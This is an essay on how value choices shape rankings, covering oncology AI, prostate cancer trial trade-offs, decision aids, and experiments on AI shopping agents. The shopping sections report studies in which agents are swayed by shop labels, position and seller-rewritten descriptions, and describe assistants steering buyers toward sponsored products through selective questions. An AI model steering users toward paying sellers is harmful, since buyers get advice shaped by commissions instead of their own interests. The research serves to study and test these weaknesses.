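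By McDougall's own account, Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. A treatment can lengthen that time without lengthening the patient's life, so the ranking could be wrong even for a patient who only wants to live longer.

IBM could reply that patients' values come in afterwards, when the doctor goes through the list with them. McDougall thinks that is too late, because the patient is then reacting to an order based on somebody else's priorities. She proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would take the patient's goals first and rank treatments by them. She modeled these on a city-planning simulation whose designers let each group state its priorities and judge plans by them. She left open how a medical system should respond when a patient's priorities change as the illness advances.

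### Advice and decisions

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Di Nucci objected that McDougall had made Watson sound more threatening by calling it AI when it was only machine learning. This hardly matters, since a ranking needs a goal whatever we call the program. Di Nucci also argued that machine learning is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of patients' different wishes. That may be true, but it is a reason to build what McDougall proposed.

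Di Nucci's third objection is more serious. He argues that Watson gives evidence-based advice while the doctor and patient still make the decision, and that respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in the advice. This distinction works well for a figure such as the five-year survival rate, but less well for a ranked list, because ranking treatments requires deciding how much survival counts against side effects.

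Di Nucci worried that McDougall's remedy, adding the patient's values, could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If surgery drops to third place, the doctor may not know whether it works badly against this cancer or whether the patient dreads incontinence. A program could avoid this by showing the expected outcomes separately from the ranking and stating the weights it used. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities in such systems as well as risks.

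Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggested measuring Watson's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, which is whether patients end up with treatments that fit what they say matters to them. Hospitals had more often checked whether Watson agreed with their specialists. In Bengaluru, India, it did in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. But this agreement doesn't show that the treatments fit the patients' values, because Watson and the specialists may both put survival first when a patient does not.

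Watson's commercial troubles had little to do with this debate. In 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents that criticised its "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and its training on invented cases. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm.

### Monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy

The ranking of treatments for early prostate cancer can depend heavily on the goal behind it. In the British ProtecT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 to one of three treatments. The men's cancers had been found through a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and had not spread. One group had active monitoring, with regular PSA tests and treatment if the cancer seemed to be progressing. Another had surgery to remove the prostate, and the third had radiotherapy with a few months of hormone treatment.

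Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and the spread of the disease after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, contains the men's own reports of side effects. Some of the 12-year figures in the table come from a conference report, UroToday's *EAU 2023* (2023).

| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
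|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Died of any cause | 22.8% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Cancer spread (metastases) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Used pads for urinary leakage, year 12 | 11% | 24% | 8% |
| Urinated at least twice a night, year 12 | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Erections sufficient for intercourse, year 12 | 17% | 13% | 15% |
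| Faecal leakage, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Each treatment does better than each of the others on at least one outcome. A man who most fears the spread of the cancer has reason to rank surgery first, radiotherapy just behind it and monitoring last. If he most fears urinary leakage, the order is radiotherapy, monitoring, surgery. If he cares most about his sex life over the next seven years, the order is monitoring, radiotherapy, surgery. If he most fears faecal leakage, radiotherapy comes last, and there is no basis for ranking the other two.

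Most men care about several of these outcomes. Surgery and radiotherapy had similar results for death and spread, so a man choosing between them may look mainly at side effects. Out of 1,000 men, about 160 more would be using pads at year 12 after surgery than after radiotherapy, and about 60 fewer would have faecal leakage. If those were his only concerns, the choice would depend on how bad he thinks faecal leakage is compared with needing pads, which the trial can't determine. Radiotherapy would be the better choice unless he thinks leakage is more than about 2.7 times as bad. About 140 fewer men would also be getting up twice a night after surgery. If he thinks getting up twice a night is a quarter as bad as needing pads, the threshold falls to about 2.1.

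Hard requirements don't remove the difficulty. If the patient will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of needing pads, only radiotherapy qualifies. Monitoring misses the limit by one percentage point, so its advantages are never considered, even though chance alone could easily produce a larger difference.

### "I want to live as long as possible"

A patient who says this seems to have given the ranker a single criterion. But the ProtecT results still allow several orders.

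Surgery had the fewest deaths from prostate cancer, with 12, compared with 16 for radiotherapy and 17 for monitoring. But radiotherapy had the highest chance of surviving the disease for 15 years, which Hamdy and colleagues estimated at 97.7 per cent, compared with 97.2 for surgery and 96.6 for monitoring. The death totals include later deaths because the researchers followed some men for up to 21 years, and seven of the 16 deaths in the radiotherapy group came after the fifteenth year. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

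Deaths from any cause are closer to what this patient asked about. There were 15.0 deaths a year per 1,000 men in both the surgery and radiotherapy groups and 16.2 in the monitoring group, a difference that could again be due to chance. A ranker could call all three equal or go by the best estimate. If the patient cares only about length of life, he should follow the best estimate, however uncertain, because side effects wouldn't count against it. But most people would refuse a high risk of incontinence for a slight chance of a few more weeks, so they care about more than length of life.

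The order also depends on which men the ranker counts as similar to the patient. The table gives deaths from prostate cancer by age at diagnosis.

| Age | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 65 or over | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Monitoring ranks first for the younger men and last for the older ones. Hamdy and colleagues advise caution, because two other trials did not find this pattern and the younger men's figures are based on only 21 deaths. Combining the age groups gives steadier figures, but they may be wrong for both a man of 52 and a man of 68.

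A ranker could instead use the spread of the cancer to predict death, as doctors often do. That would put monitoring clearly last, since about twice as many men in that group developed metastases, but the groups showed no detectable difference in deaths by 15 years. Of the men whose cancer had spread by year 10, 3 of 22 in the monitoring group had died of it by year 15, compared with 2 of 8 after surgery and 7 of 10 after radiotherapy. Hamdy and colleagues question whether spread is a reliable guide to how deadly these cancers are. Watson's measure, disease-free survival, has the same weakness. A patient may still want to avoid metastases because they can be painful and often lead to long-term hormone treatment.

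### Leaving the order to the patient

Doctors can use patient decision aids to avoid producing a single ranking. These leaflets, videos or websites explain the benefits and harms of each option and help patients work out which of these matter most to them. They are meant to prepare patients for a conversation with a doctor, not to replace it.

An international group of researchers maintains quality standards for decision aids. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template*, which describes an aid for people with a genetic risk of cancer, quotes the requirement to show good and bad features in equal detail, for example with "similar fonts, order, and display of statistical information". Designers still have many choices. In this aid, users asked for several revisions to the table comparing the options, and the designers made the section on probabilities optional.

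*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) defines balance as a complete and unbiased presentation that lets people process the information without bias. To be complete, an aid may have to include doing nothing as an option, or at least explain what would happen if the patient did nothing. In six studies of aids that set the options side by side, 71 to 96 per cent of users called the aid balanced, compared with 16 to 57 per cent in four studies of other aids. These figures reflect users' impressions, and a neat table could look balanced while leaving out a serious harm.

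Equal detail is a way of weighting information, because it gives a rare, mild side effect as much space as a common, severe one. The current definition of balanced information, in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021), partly accounts for this. It requires an aid to favour no option but also to help people focus on "important elements", which somebody has to select.

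Researchers disagree about whether a decision aid should ever favor one option. Suppose many men believe that any cancer must be cut out at once. Some ethicists would allow the aid to list monitoring first to counteract that belief. Others would keep the comparison balanced and correct the mistake in a separate section. The separate section seems better, because readers can see the correction and judge it for themselves. Where one option is plainly best, Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that designers openly call the product a health promotion tool.

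Most aids also include an exercise to help patients find out what they want. A man might rate from 0 to 10 how much he wants to avoid leakage, bowel trouble or the spread of the cancer. Some exercises then show him which treatment fits his ratings best. This ranks the treatments again, with the same problems that the Better Life Index had with weights. A rating of 9 for avoiding leakage means little until he knows that leakage affects 8 men in 100 with one treatment and 24 in 100 with another.

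The evidence that decision aids help is strong. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a 2024 review of the research up to March 2022, covers 209 studies with 107,698 adults and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids had these effects:

- Knowledge rose by about 12 points on a scale of 100.
- People were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
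- They were 28 per cent less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.
- They felt clearer about their own values, by about 8 points out of 100.
- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

The last figure implies that if 40 patients in 100 would make such a choice without an aid, 70 would with one. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in this figure because just 21 of the studies measured that outcome. The aids made no difference to regret. They added about a minute and a half to a consultation when the doctor and patient used them together.

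Debrabander and Mertes wanted to apply the same measure to Watson, counting how often patients' choices match their values. To use it, researchers must first decide which treatment a patient's values favour. They can do so for a man who cares only about avoiding leakage. If another man cares equally about avoiding leakage and stopping the cancer from spreading, there may be no single treatment to compare his choice with.

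### How order and wording change choices

Even a decision aid that doesn't rank treatments has to present one first and choose words to describe it. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who had radiotherapy, all survived the treatment, 77 were alive after a year and 22 after five years. Radiotherapy was preferred by 18 per cent of people when the researchers gave the figures as survivors and by 44 per cent when they gave the same figures as deaths, probably because surgery sounds much worse as 10 deaths against none than as 90 survivors against 100. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

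A decision aid can reduce this effect by giving both versions, but it can't present information in both orders at once. In 2010 Peter Ubel and colleagues tested an aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, on 663 women at high risk. Women who read about the drug's risks first viewed it more favorably than women who read about its benefits first. The difference disappeared among women who also received information about their other health risks, so designers may be able to weaken an order effect without finding a neutral order.

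Defaults can have a larger effect. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports an experiment in which Chinese patients with advanced cancer filled in forms about their future care. Treatment to extend life was chosen by 32.6 per cent of patients when the form had comfort already selected, and by 66 per cent when it had life extension already selected. The researchers conclude that the patients had no deep preferences. Some may also have taken the default as the hospital's advice, which would be sensible for an unsure patient to follow.

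These effects do not always last until treatment. In *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, men received either a simple or a complex aid. Before they met their doctors, the two groups differed in how many were considering radiotherapy or monitoring. Six months after diagnosis, their treatments were similar. Of the men given the simple aid, 46 per cent had chosen monitoring, compared with 52 per cent of those given the complex one, a difference that could be due to chance. The conversation with the doctor may have corrected the aid's influence or replaced it with the doctor's own. But the trial was too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points or more.

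### Language models as advisers

Patients and doctors can now ask a language model the same questions and describe the patient's goals in plain words, as McDougall wanted. The model can also pick up values from how someone frames the request. Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues showed this in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), using GPT-4, a model since replaced, and the case of a boy who might benefit from growth hormone. The model supported treatment when given the role of the boy's specialist and opposed it when given the role of the insurer's representative. The medical facts were the same, so the role must have determined how the model weighed them.

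Developers also bring in values when they decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) grades models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria that 262 physicians wrote and weighted from −10 to 10 points. Doctors are the right people to decide how badly a model has failed if it misses a heart attack, but they have no special authority over how a patient should weigh the risk of leakage against the risk that a cancer spreads.

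In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on health questions that people answer differently depending on their values. They found that existing techniques for making models reflect a range of outlooks did not work well for differing beliefs about health. The study measured how well a model represents many people, which is different from how well it follows one person's priorities.

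To test value-flexibility directly, a tester could give a model the ProtecT figures and change only what the patient says. The model should recommend radiotherapy if he most fears urinary leakage and monitoring or surgery if he most fears bowel trouble, while reporting the same figures each time. A model could fail by recommending surgery to everyone, which a tester would soon notice. It could also fail by misrepresenting the evidence to suit the patient, for example by telling a man who dreads an operation that monitoring carries no extra risk of spread. That would be harder to notice because the recommendation would fit his stated values.

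### What a clear-minded patient leaves open

Even if a patient knows exactly how he would trade every outcome in the table against every other, the ranker still has to decide which evidence to use, over what period to compare the treatments, and how to handle risk.

ProtecT's great advantage is that it assigned treatments at random. But the men joined between 1999 and 2009, before doctors routinely used MRI scans to find the cancers that need treating, and more than a third turned out to have intermediate or high-risk disease. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* therefore warns against applying the monitoring group's results directly to men whose cancers modern tests have confirmed as low-risk. These men may well do better under monitoring than the table suggests.

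*Patient-reported outcomes* is more recent but also has a weakness, because it did not assign men to treatments at random. It follows 6,265 men with low-risk cancer in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who joined between 2016 and 2023. After a year, men under monitoring reported stable function. Sexual function fell by 12 points after radiotherapy, by 30 after ordinary surgery and by 35 after surgery that spared the nerves needed for erections. The fall was probably largest in the last group because surgeons spared the nerves in men whose function was good to begin with and who had more to lose. Differences like this between patients can distort any comparison between the treatments.

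The ranker also has to decide what "monitoring" means. By the end of follow-up, 61 per cent of the monitoring group had had surgery, radiotherapy or another radical treatment, so the 11 per cent who used pads include men who had an operation later. The 11 per cent figure is right for a patient who would start with monitoring and reconsider if his results worsened. It is probably too high for a patient who would always refuse surgery, and his risk of spread may be higher than the table shows.

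A ranking can depend on when outcomes are measured, because the gaps between treatments change over time. At year 7, 30 per cent of the monitoring group had erections sufficient for intercourse, compared with 18 per cent of the surgery group. By year 12 the gap was four points, mainly because the monitored men had aged. A ranking based on the year-12 figures would give almost no weight to a loss that lasted for years. In McNeil's lung cancer example, radiotherapy has the higher survival rate after one year and surgery has the higher rate after five.

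Even if everyone agreed on the figures and the period, the ranking would still depend on how the patient weighs risk. One treatment might give him ten years of life for certain, while another gives either four years or eighteen, with equal chances. The second has the higher average, eleven years, but a patient who wants to live as long as possible could reasonably choose either. Ranking by the average assumes that he doesn't mind the risk. In 1978 McNeil and colleagues interviewed 14 patients with lung cancer and found that many did mind. For some, radiotherapy was a better choice than surgery despite its lower five-year survival, because they were unwilling to risk dying in the operation.

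A doctor or a program can ask the patient which period matters to him and whether he would take the gamble, though few patients would think to mention either. His preferences can't settle whether an old randomised trial predicts his future better than a recent study without random assignment, because that is a factual question. He can say how cautious he wants his doctor to be when the studies conflict, but he needs somebody else to judge how far to trust them.

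## AI assistants that recommend products

People also ask AI assistants what to buy. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites Amazon's report that 250 million customers have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. Some assistants can also place the order. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. A web shop can show thirty products and let the customer choose, but an assistant that names or buys a single product has to choose which one ranks first.

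### One request, step by step

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) divides product advice into parts that can be checked separately. Its example is a parent who wants an SUV or minivan with six seats for at most $20,000 and prefers lower running costs. The entries for inferences and assumptions below are invented.

| Part of the advice | In this request |
|---|---|
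| Stated facts | Six seats, at most $20,000, SUV or minivan, low running costs |
| Inferences from those facts | The car will often carry several passengers |
| Assumptions the assistant adds | The family lives in the United States |
| Hard requirements | At least six seats, the price limit, one of two body types |
| Soft preferences | Lower running costs |
| Candidates | The cars considered, and those left after filtering |
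| Final choice | The car recommended |

Hallak and colleagues list nineteen ways such advice can go wrong. Suppose a parent needs a car with six seats, and an assistant recommends one with five. The assistant may have noted six seats but then written down five as the requirement, or it may have recorded the requirement correctly and failed to apply it. Both errors lead to the same unsuitable recommendation, but an engineer would have to fix a different step in each case.

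Suppose the assistant finds four cars. The figures are invented.

| Car | Type | Seats | Price | Running costs per year at 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minivan | 7 | $17,000 | $2,400 |
| E | SUV | 7 | $19,000 | $2,000 |
| F | SUV | 5 | $15,000 | $1,800 |
| G | Minivan | 7 | $18,500 | $2,500 |

F has too few seats, and D dominates G on price and running costs. That leaves D and E.

If an assistant changes "SUV or minivan" to "SUV only", it recommends E without comparing it with D. The parent can't tell, because E meets every requirement in the request. Hallak and colleagues count this as an error even if E is the better car. They don't count it as an error if the assistant only shortlists SUVs, provided those cars fit the request. This distinction matters to an engineer, even though the parent misses D in both cases.

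To choose between D and E, the assistant has to assume something the parent didn't say. Taken literally, the request favors E, because the parent gave price only as a limit and asked for low running costs. But most people with a limit of $20,000 would still rather pay $17,000. If the assistant assumes this parent would too, it has to weigh saving $2,000 now against saving $400 a year later. If the difference in running costs is all fuel, at 4 cents a mile, and resale value is ignored, E becomes the cheaper car after 50,000 miles, or five years at 10,000 miles a year. The parent didn't mention the family's mileage or how long they keep their cars.

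Hallak and colleagues examined 149 real requests for car advice and could not tell from 75 of them which country the buyer lived in. An assistant would have to assume a country or ask for it before recommending a car that is on sale nearby.

An assistant may fill in details the user didn't specify, but it should not rule out options the user deliberately left open or present its own guess as the user's wish. If someone mentions harsh winters, the assistant has reason to ask about snow, but not to reject every car without four-wheel drive.

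Labelling assumptions helps users see and correct wrong guesses. An automatic check of 100 structured answers from each of seven models flagged unlabelled assumptions in 41 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and in none from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The check looks only for the label, so an unreasonable assumption passes if it is labelled.

### How often advice breaks a stated requirement

The 149 requests came from a Reddit forum in early 2019, and each specified a transmission type or which wheels the engine should drive. Seven models answered each request three times, giving 3,129 answers. Hallak and colleagues compared the recommended cars with government records and manufacturers' specifications.

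Checks confirmed that 34 answers conflicted with what the buyer had asked for and 356 met the requirement. The other 2,739, about seven in eight, mostly could not be settled, because a car's name often covers versions with different gearboxes, and what a manufacturer sells under one name varies by year and country.

Half of the 34 conflicts came from one small model, Mistral-14B. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had none, but 770 of their 894 answers were left unsettled. The overall rate of about 1 per cent is therefore a minimum. Dividing 34 by the 390 settled answers gives 9 per cent, but this is no better as an estimate. The researchers followed up every suspected conflict but accepted a car as suitable only where the records clearly covered it. They also did not check prices or other requirements, such as the number of seats.

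Simpler requirements are easier to audit. Of 924 answers to people who wanted headphones with a particular connection, such as Bluetooth, 795 met the requirement and none demonstrably broke it.

### Does the request change the choice?

An assistant could satisfy the hard requirements and still ignore the user's preferences. To test whether models use a user's request at all, Hallak and colleagues gave four models lists of five products. Each list had one product that people had named in reply to the request and four popular ones. GPT-5.4 chose the car from the replies 5 per cent of the time when asked which was best in general, and 59 per cent of the time when it saw the request and had to choose for that user.

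The product from the replies was usually the least popular on the list, which could explain this result more simply than careful reading does. A rule that always picked the least popular car, regardless of the request, would have scored 86 per cent.

A second experiment removed this clue. For each of 94 requests, the researchers paired a car from the replies with another car that people mentioned about as often. They showed the models each pair in both orders, with the real request, no request, or another person's request. The models could choose a car or answer that the two were equally good, that neither was suitable, or that they had too little information.

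| Model and request | Car from the replies | Other car | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, real request | 86 | 65 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, no request | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| GPT-5.4, somebody else's | 29 | 27 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, real request | 84 | 49 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no request | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, somebody else's | 25 | 26 | 137 |

When given no request, both models always declined to choose between the cars, which is the right answer if the ranking depends on what the user wants. When given somebody else's request, they mostly rejected both cars, often because that person wanted a different kind of car. The request clearly affected whether the models found a car suitable.

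It is much less clear that the request helped the models rank two suitable cars. When GPT-5.4 chose a car for the real request, it picked the one from the replies 57 per cent of the time, which could be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63 per cent of the time. Even a higher figure would be hard to interpret, because the car from the replies is not necessarily the better choice. In a larger set of car requests, four in five of the top-rated suggestions appeared in only one comment each. If someone asks for a "large and cheap" car, the commenter may give more weight to size and the model more to price without either misreading the request.

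Hallak and colleagues also showed six models their own earlier recommendation beside an alternative from the replies, again in both orders. In about a quarter of trials (94 of 367), Llama-8B, a small model, picked whichever car came first. The other five kept their own recommendation in both orders 79 to 86 per cent of the time.

### A shop with shuffled shelves

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured what influences the choices of shopping agents, AI programs that read a shop's pages and buy on a person's behalf. They built a mock shop called ACES that showed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from staplers to washing machines, and shuffled the products at random. They also varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall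 Pick". As with Expedia's random hotel lists, the shuffling separates the effect of a product's position from the effect of its quality.

The instructions said that the customer had no particular requirements and told the agent to judge what would suit a typical person. The researchers then fitted a formula in which each product j has a score U, and

chance of choosing j = exp(Uj) / (exp(U1) + … + exp(U8))

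For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10 per cent chance therefore rises to 24 per cent. The table applies the estimates for three models to a product that starts at 10 per cent.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
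| Price 10 per cent higher | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product if it was labelled as an advertisement. But if the advertiser's payment also moves the product from the bottom row to the top, Claude Sonnet 4's chance of choosing it rises from 10 to about 25 per cent despite the label. The "Overall Pick" label had a much larger effect. The shop assigns this label, so an agent that trusts it indirectly follows the shop's ranking.

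These figures imply a rate at which each model trades price against rating. For an extra tenth of a star on a $30 lamp, GPT-4.1 would pay about $20 more, Claude Sonnet 4 about $10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about $8. The customer had stated no preferences, so each agent needed some rate, and none of these is demonstrably wrong. But a customer who chooses an assistant also chooses its rate, probably without knowing that it has one.

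Position is different because it gives buyers no reason to want a product. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row helped a product about as much as halving its price, an effect large enough to do far more than break ties. The agents also preferred different columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right, so a shop could not find one position that was best for all agents.

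When the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, that product was the better choice whatever the customer's priorities, but GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29 per cent. The same models were better at following stated requirements, and made almost no errors when the customer set a budget or named a colour or brand.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. Position still affected their choices when they read a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

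### Do newer models still favour the top?

Newer models have replaced all three, and even a small update can change the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its test version and the top row in its official release.

More recent experiments generally find that position has a weaker effect. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended a hotel about 2 percentage points less often when it was listed second rather than first, and about 4 points less often when it was listed fifth. Position made almost no difference for most models, but one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

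Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The models inspected more listings than people did, and a low position deterred them less. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choice mainly when the researchers had set them to reason briefly, so a company that shortens its assistant's reasoning to save money may be reintroducing position bias.

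The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with ACES, but position effects do look like a fault that engineers can reduce. Even a well-engineered assistant will still need a rate for trading off price against quality.

### What a sentence is worth

A seller who cannot buy a higher ranking can still rewrite the product's description. In the ACES shop, an AI program rewrote one product's text in each category without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but a few raised market share by more than 20 points.

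In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much the wording of a product description affects a model's choice, using mostly older models. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price measures what the sentence is worth to the seller.

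In six of the tests, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal. But the premium for that sentence ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent of the price, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product gives the buyer some information, if it is true. Yet one of the largest premiums went to a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" when its rival's text reported the same fact by saying that 1 in 10 buyers returns it.

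The experiment also shows that averaging results can hide a model's bias toward the product listed first. If the tester alternates the order of two products, a model that always picks the first will choose each of them half the time, as would a model that finds them equally good. Testers therefore have to look at each order separately, as Hallak and colleagues did with Llama-8B.

### If shops and sellers both learn

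Shops control positions and sellers control descriptions, so both might learn to exploit the same weaknesses. Affonso simulated a market with six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The agent scores each product by

U = αq − βp + B

Here q is quality, p is price, α and β are their weights, and B adds up the effects of position, endorsements, manipulative wording and decoys. The platform and the sellers try strategies over 20,000 rounds and repeat the profitable ones. The benefit to consumers is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

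When both sides learned, this benefit fell by 37 per cent compared with a market where the platform ranked by quality and sellers did not manipulate. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27 per cent. When only the sellers learned, consumers gained about 10 per cent, because better products earned higher margins in the simulation and their sellers could spend more on descriptions. Affonso calls the joint result "vertical tacit collusion", because the platform and the sellers harm buyers together without any agreement that competition authorities could find.

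Affonso simulated the assistant rather than testing a real one. Its biases were set in advance, guided by experiments such as ACES, and the size of the harm depends on those settings. Position alone accounted for a loss of 29 per cent. The harm disappears when the biases are removed from the simulation, and it should be much smaller if position effects in newer models are as small as the hotel experiment suggests.

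The simulation is more useful for showing that the platform has the power to prevent the harm. With the platform's ranking rule held fixed, sellers' manipulation helped consumers as long as quality made up at least a third of the ranking, but hurt them badly when the platform ranked by payment alone. That pattern also depends on the assumption that good sellers can afford more manipulation, which may not hold in markets where a worthless product costs almost nothing to make.

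### Asking instead of assuming

An assistant that lacks a criterion can ask for it. In the car example, it could ask whether the family expects to drive the car more than 50,000 miles. The parent can estimate this, and the answer settles the choice, at least for a buyer who wants to spend as little as possible in total. Asking whether price matters more than running costs would achieve little, because the parent has never thought about how to weigh them and the answer "running costs" could still favour either car.

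The value of the question can be calculated. Suppose half of the families who send this request will drive 30,000 miles and half 80,000.

| Distance driven | Cheaper car overall | Saving over the other |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 miles | D | $800 |
| 80,000 miles | E | $1,200 |

An assistant that doesn't ask should recommend E, which costs half of the families $800 more than D would have. Asking saves $400 on average, which is well worth a minute of their time. For two staplers that differ by a dollar, asking would save only a few cents, so the assistant should just pick one. The assistant doesn't need to ask about G, because no answer on price or mileage would put G above D.

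The assistant must know which cars are still options before it can find such a question. Models differ in when they ask. In the shopping tasks of *EComAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 searched at length and typically asked its first question about halfway through, while GPT-5.4 searched less and asked almost at the start. An early question can prevent a wasted search, for example by establishing the country. It is better to ask about trade-offs once the assistant knows which ones the available products involve.

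Developers can also train models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) began with written profiles of people's film tastes. They deleted one detail at a time, the most specific first, and had a model write the question that would recover each detail. They then trained a second model on these steps in reverse, which taught it to start with general questions, such as those about favourite genres, and then ask about directors. It recovered more of the profiles than it had before training.

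The answers came from another model that had been given the full profile. Such a respondent doesn't get bored or give up, and its preferences are fixed before the conversation starts. The experiment supports the claim that better questions extract more information, but it cannot show how many questions a real shopper will tolerate. Most purchases also don't require a whole profile. An assistant could limit the burden by asking only when the answer might change its recommendation, and by offering a provisional choice that the user can accept without answering.

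An assistant's questions can steer a shopper as well as gather information. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility with synthetic shoppers. Suppose the maker of E pays the assistant a commission. The assistant could ask how much the parent worries about fuel prices and never mention the $2,000 difference in price. The parent would answer sincerely, and the recommendation would follow from those answers, but the company would have chosen which of the parent's concerns affected the recommendation.

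### Advertising and commissions

A payment can influence the advice at any stage. The company might consider only cars from dealers who pay, ask questions that favor those dealers, or name their car at the end. If the parent hasn't mentioned mileage, both D and E are defensible, so the company could choose between them based on commission without making a visible error. Either answer would pass Hallak and colleagues' audit of stated requirements.

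*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) tested how an AI assistant can influence which products people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 people shopped for an e-book, some through a search page and others by talking to an AI assistant. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, people chose sponsored books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently.

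Participants could also say whether they would rather keep their book or have a dollar. On this measure, the people whom the assistant had persuaded were not detectably worse off. Perhaps many of the books would have suited them about equally well, and the sponsorship mostly affected choices where they had no strong preference. But the measure is crude, because someone may prefer a mediocre free book to a dollar and still have missed a much better one. The result is also weak evidence about expensive purchases, where a persuasive assistant could cost a buyer hundreds of dollars.

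Users may be able to protect themselves by asking for a table, which puts the alternatives side by side and makes it harder to leave out the cheaper one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding this request, which takes about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The exception was sponsored products that harm the buyer, for which the paper concludes that educating users is not a remedy. The defence also depends on users suspecting that they need it.

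A model may favour a product even when no one has paid for the recommendation. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, asked models from 2026 to recommend products in 161 categories. For tools that write software, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to recommend Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude. This could happen without any instruction from the developer, because a model's training data may have contained more about its maker's products. The cause makes little difference to the user, and a ban on self-preferencing would not normally depend on the motive.

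In the ACES and e-book experiments, researchers built the shop or wrote the assistant's instructions themselves. The experiments show how models respond to advertising and how well they can sell, but not whether any company lets payments influence the assistant it offers the public. Outsiders can add or remove a "Sponsored" label on a page, but not a commission agreed between an assistant's owner and a car dealer.

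A company that promises to keep commissions separate from recommendations could let an examiner test this by sending the parent's request many times, changing only which dealer pays. The tests should include families who drive 30,000 miles, families who drive 80,000 and families who don't give their mileage. If the payment changes the answer for either of the first two groups, it is overriding what the user wants. If it changes the answer only for the third group, it is taking the place of information the assistant could have asked for.

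## AI assistants that advise on personal decisions

A woman tells an AI assistant that a company in Singapore has offered her a job, and that her father, who lives twenty minutes away, is seriously ill. She asks whether she should go. She adds only that her career and her family both matter to her.

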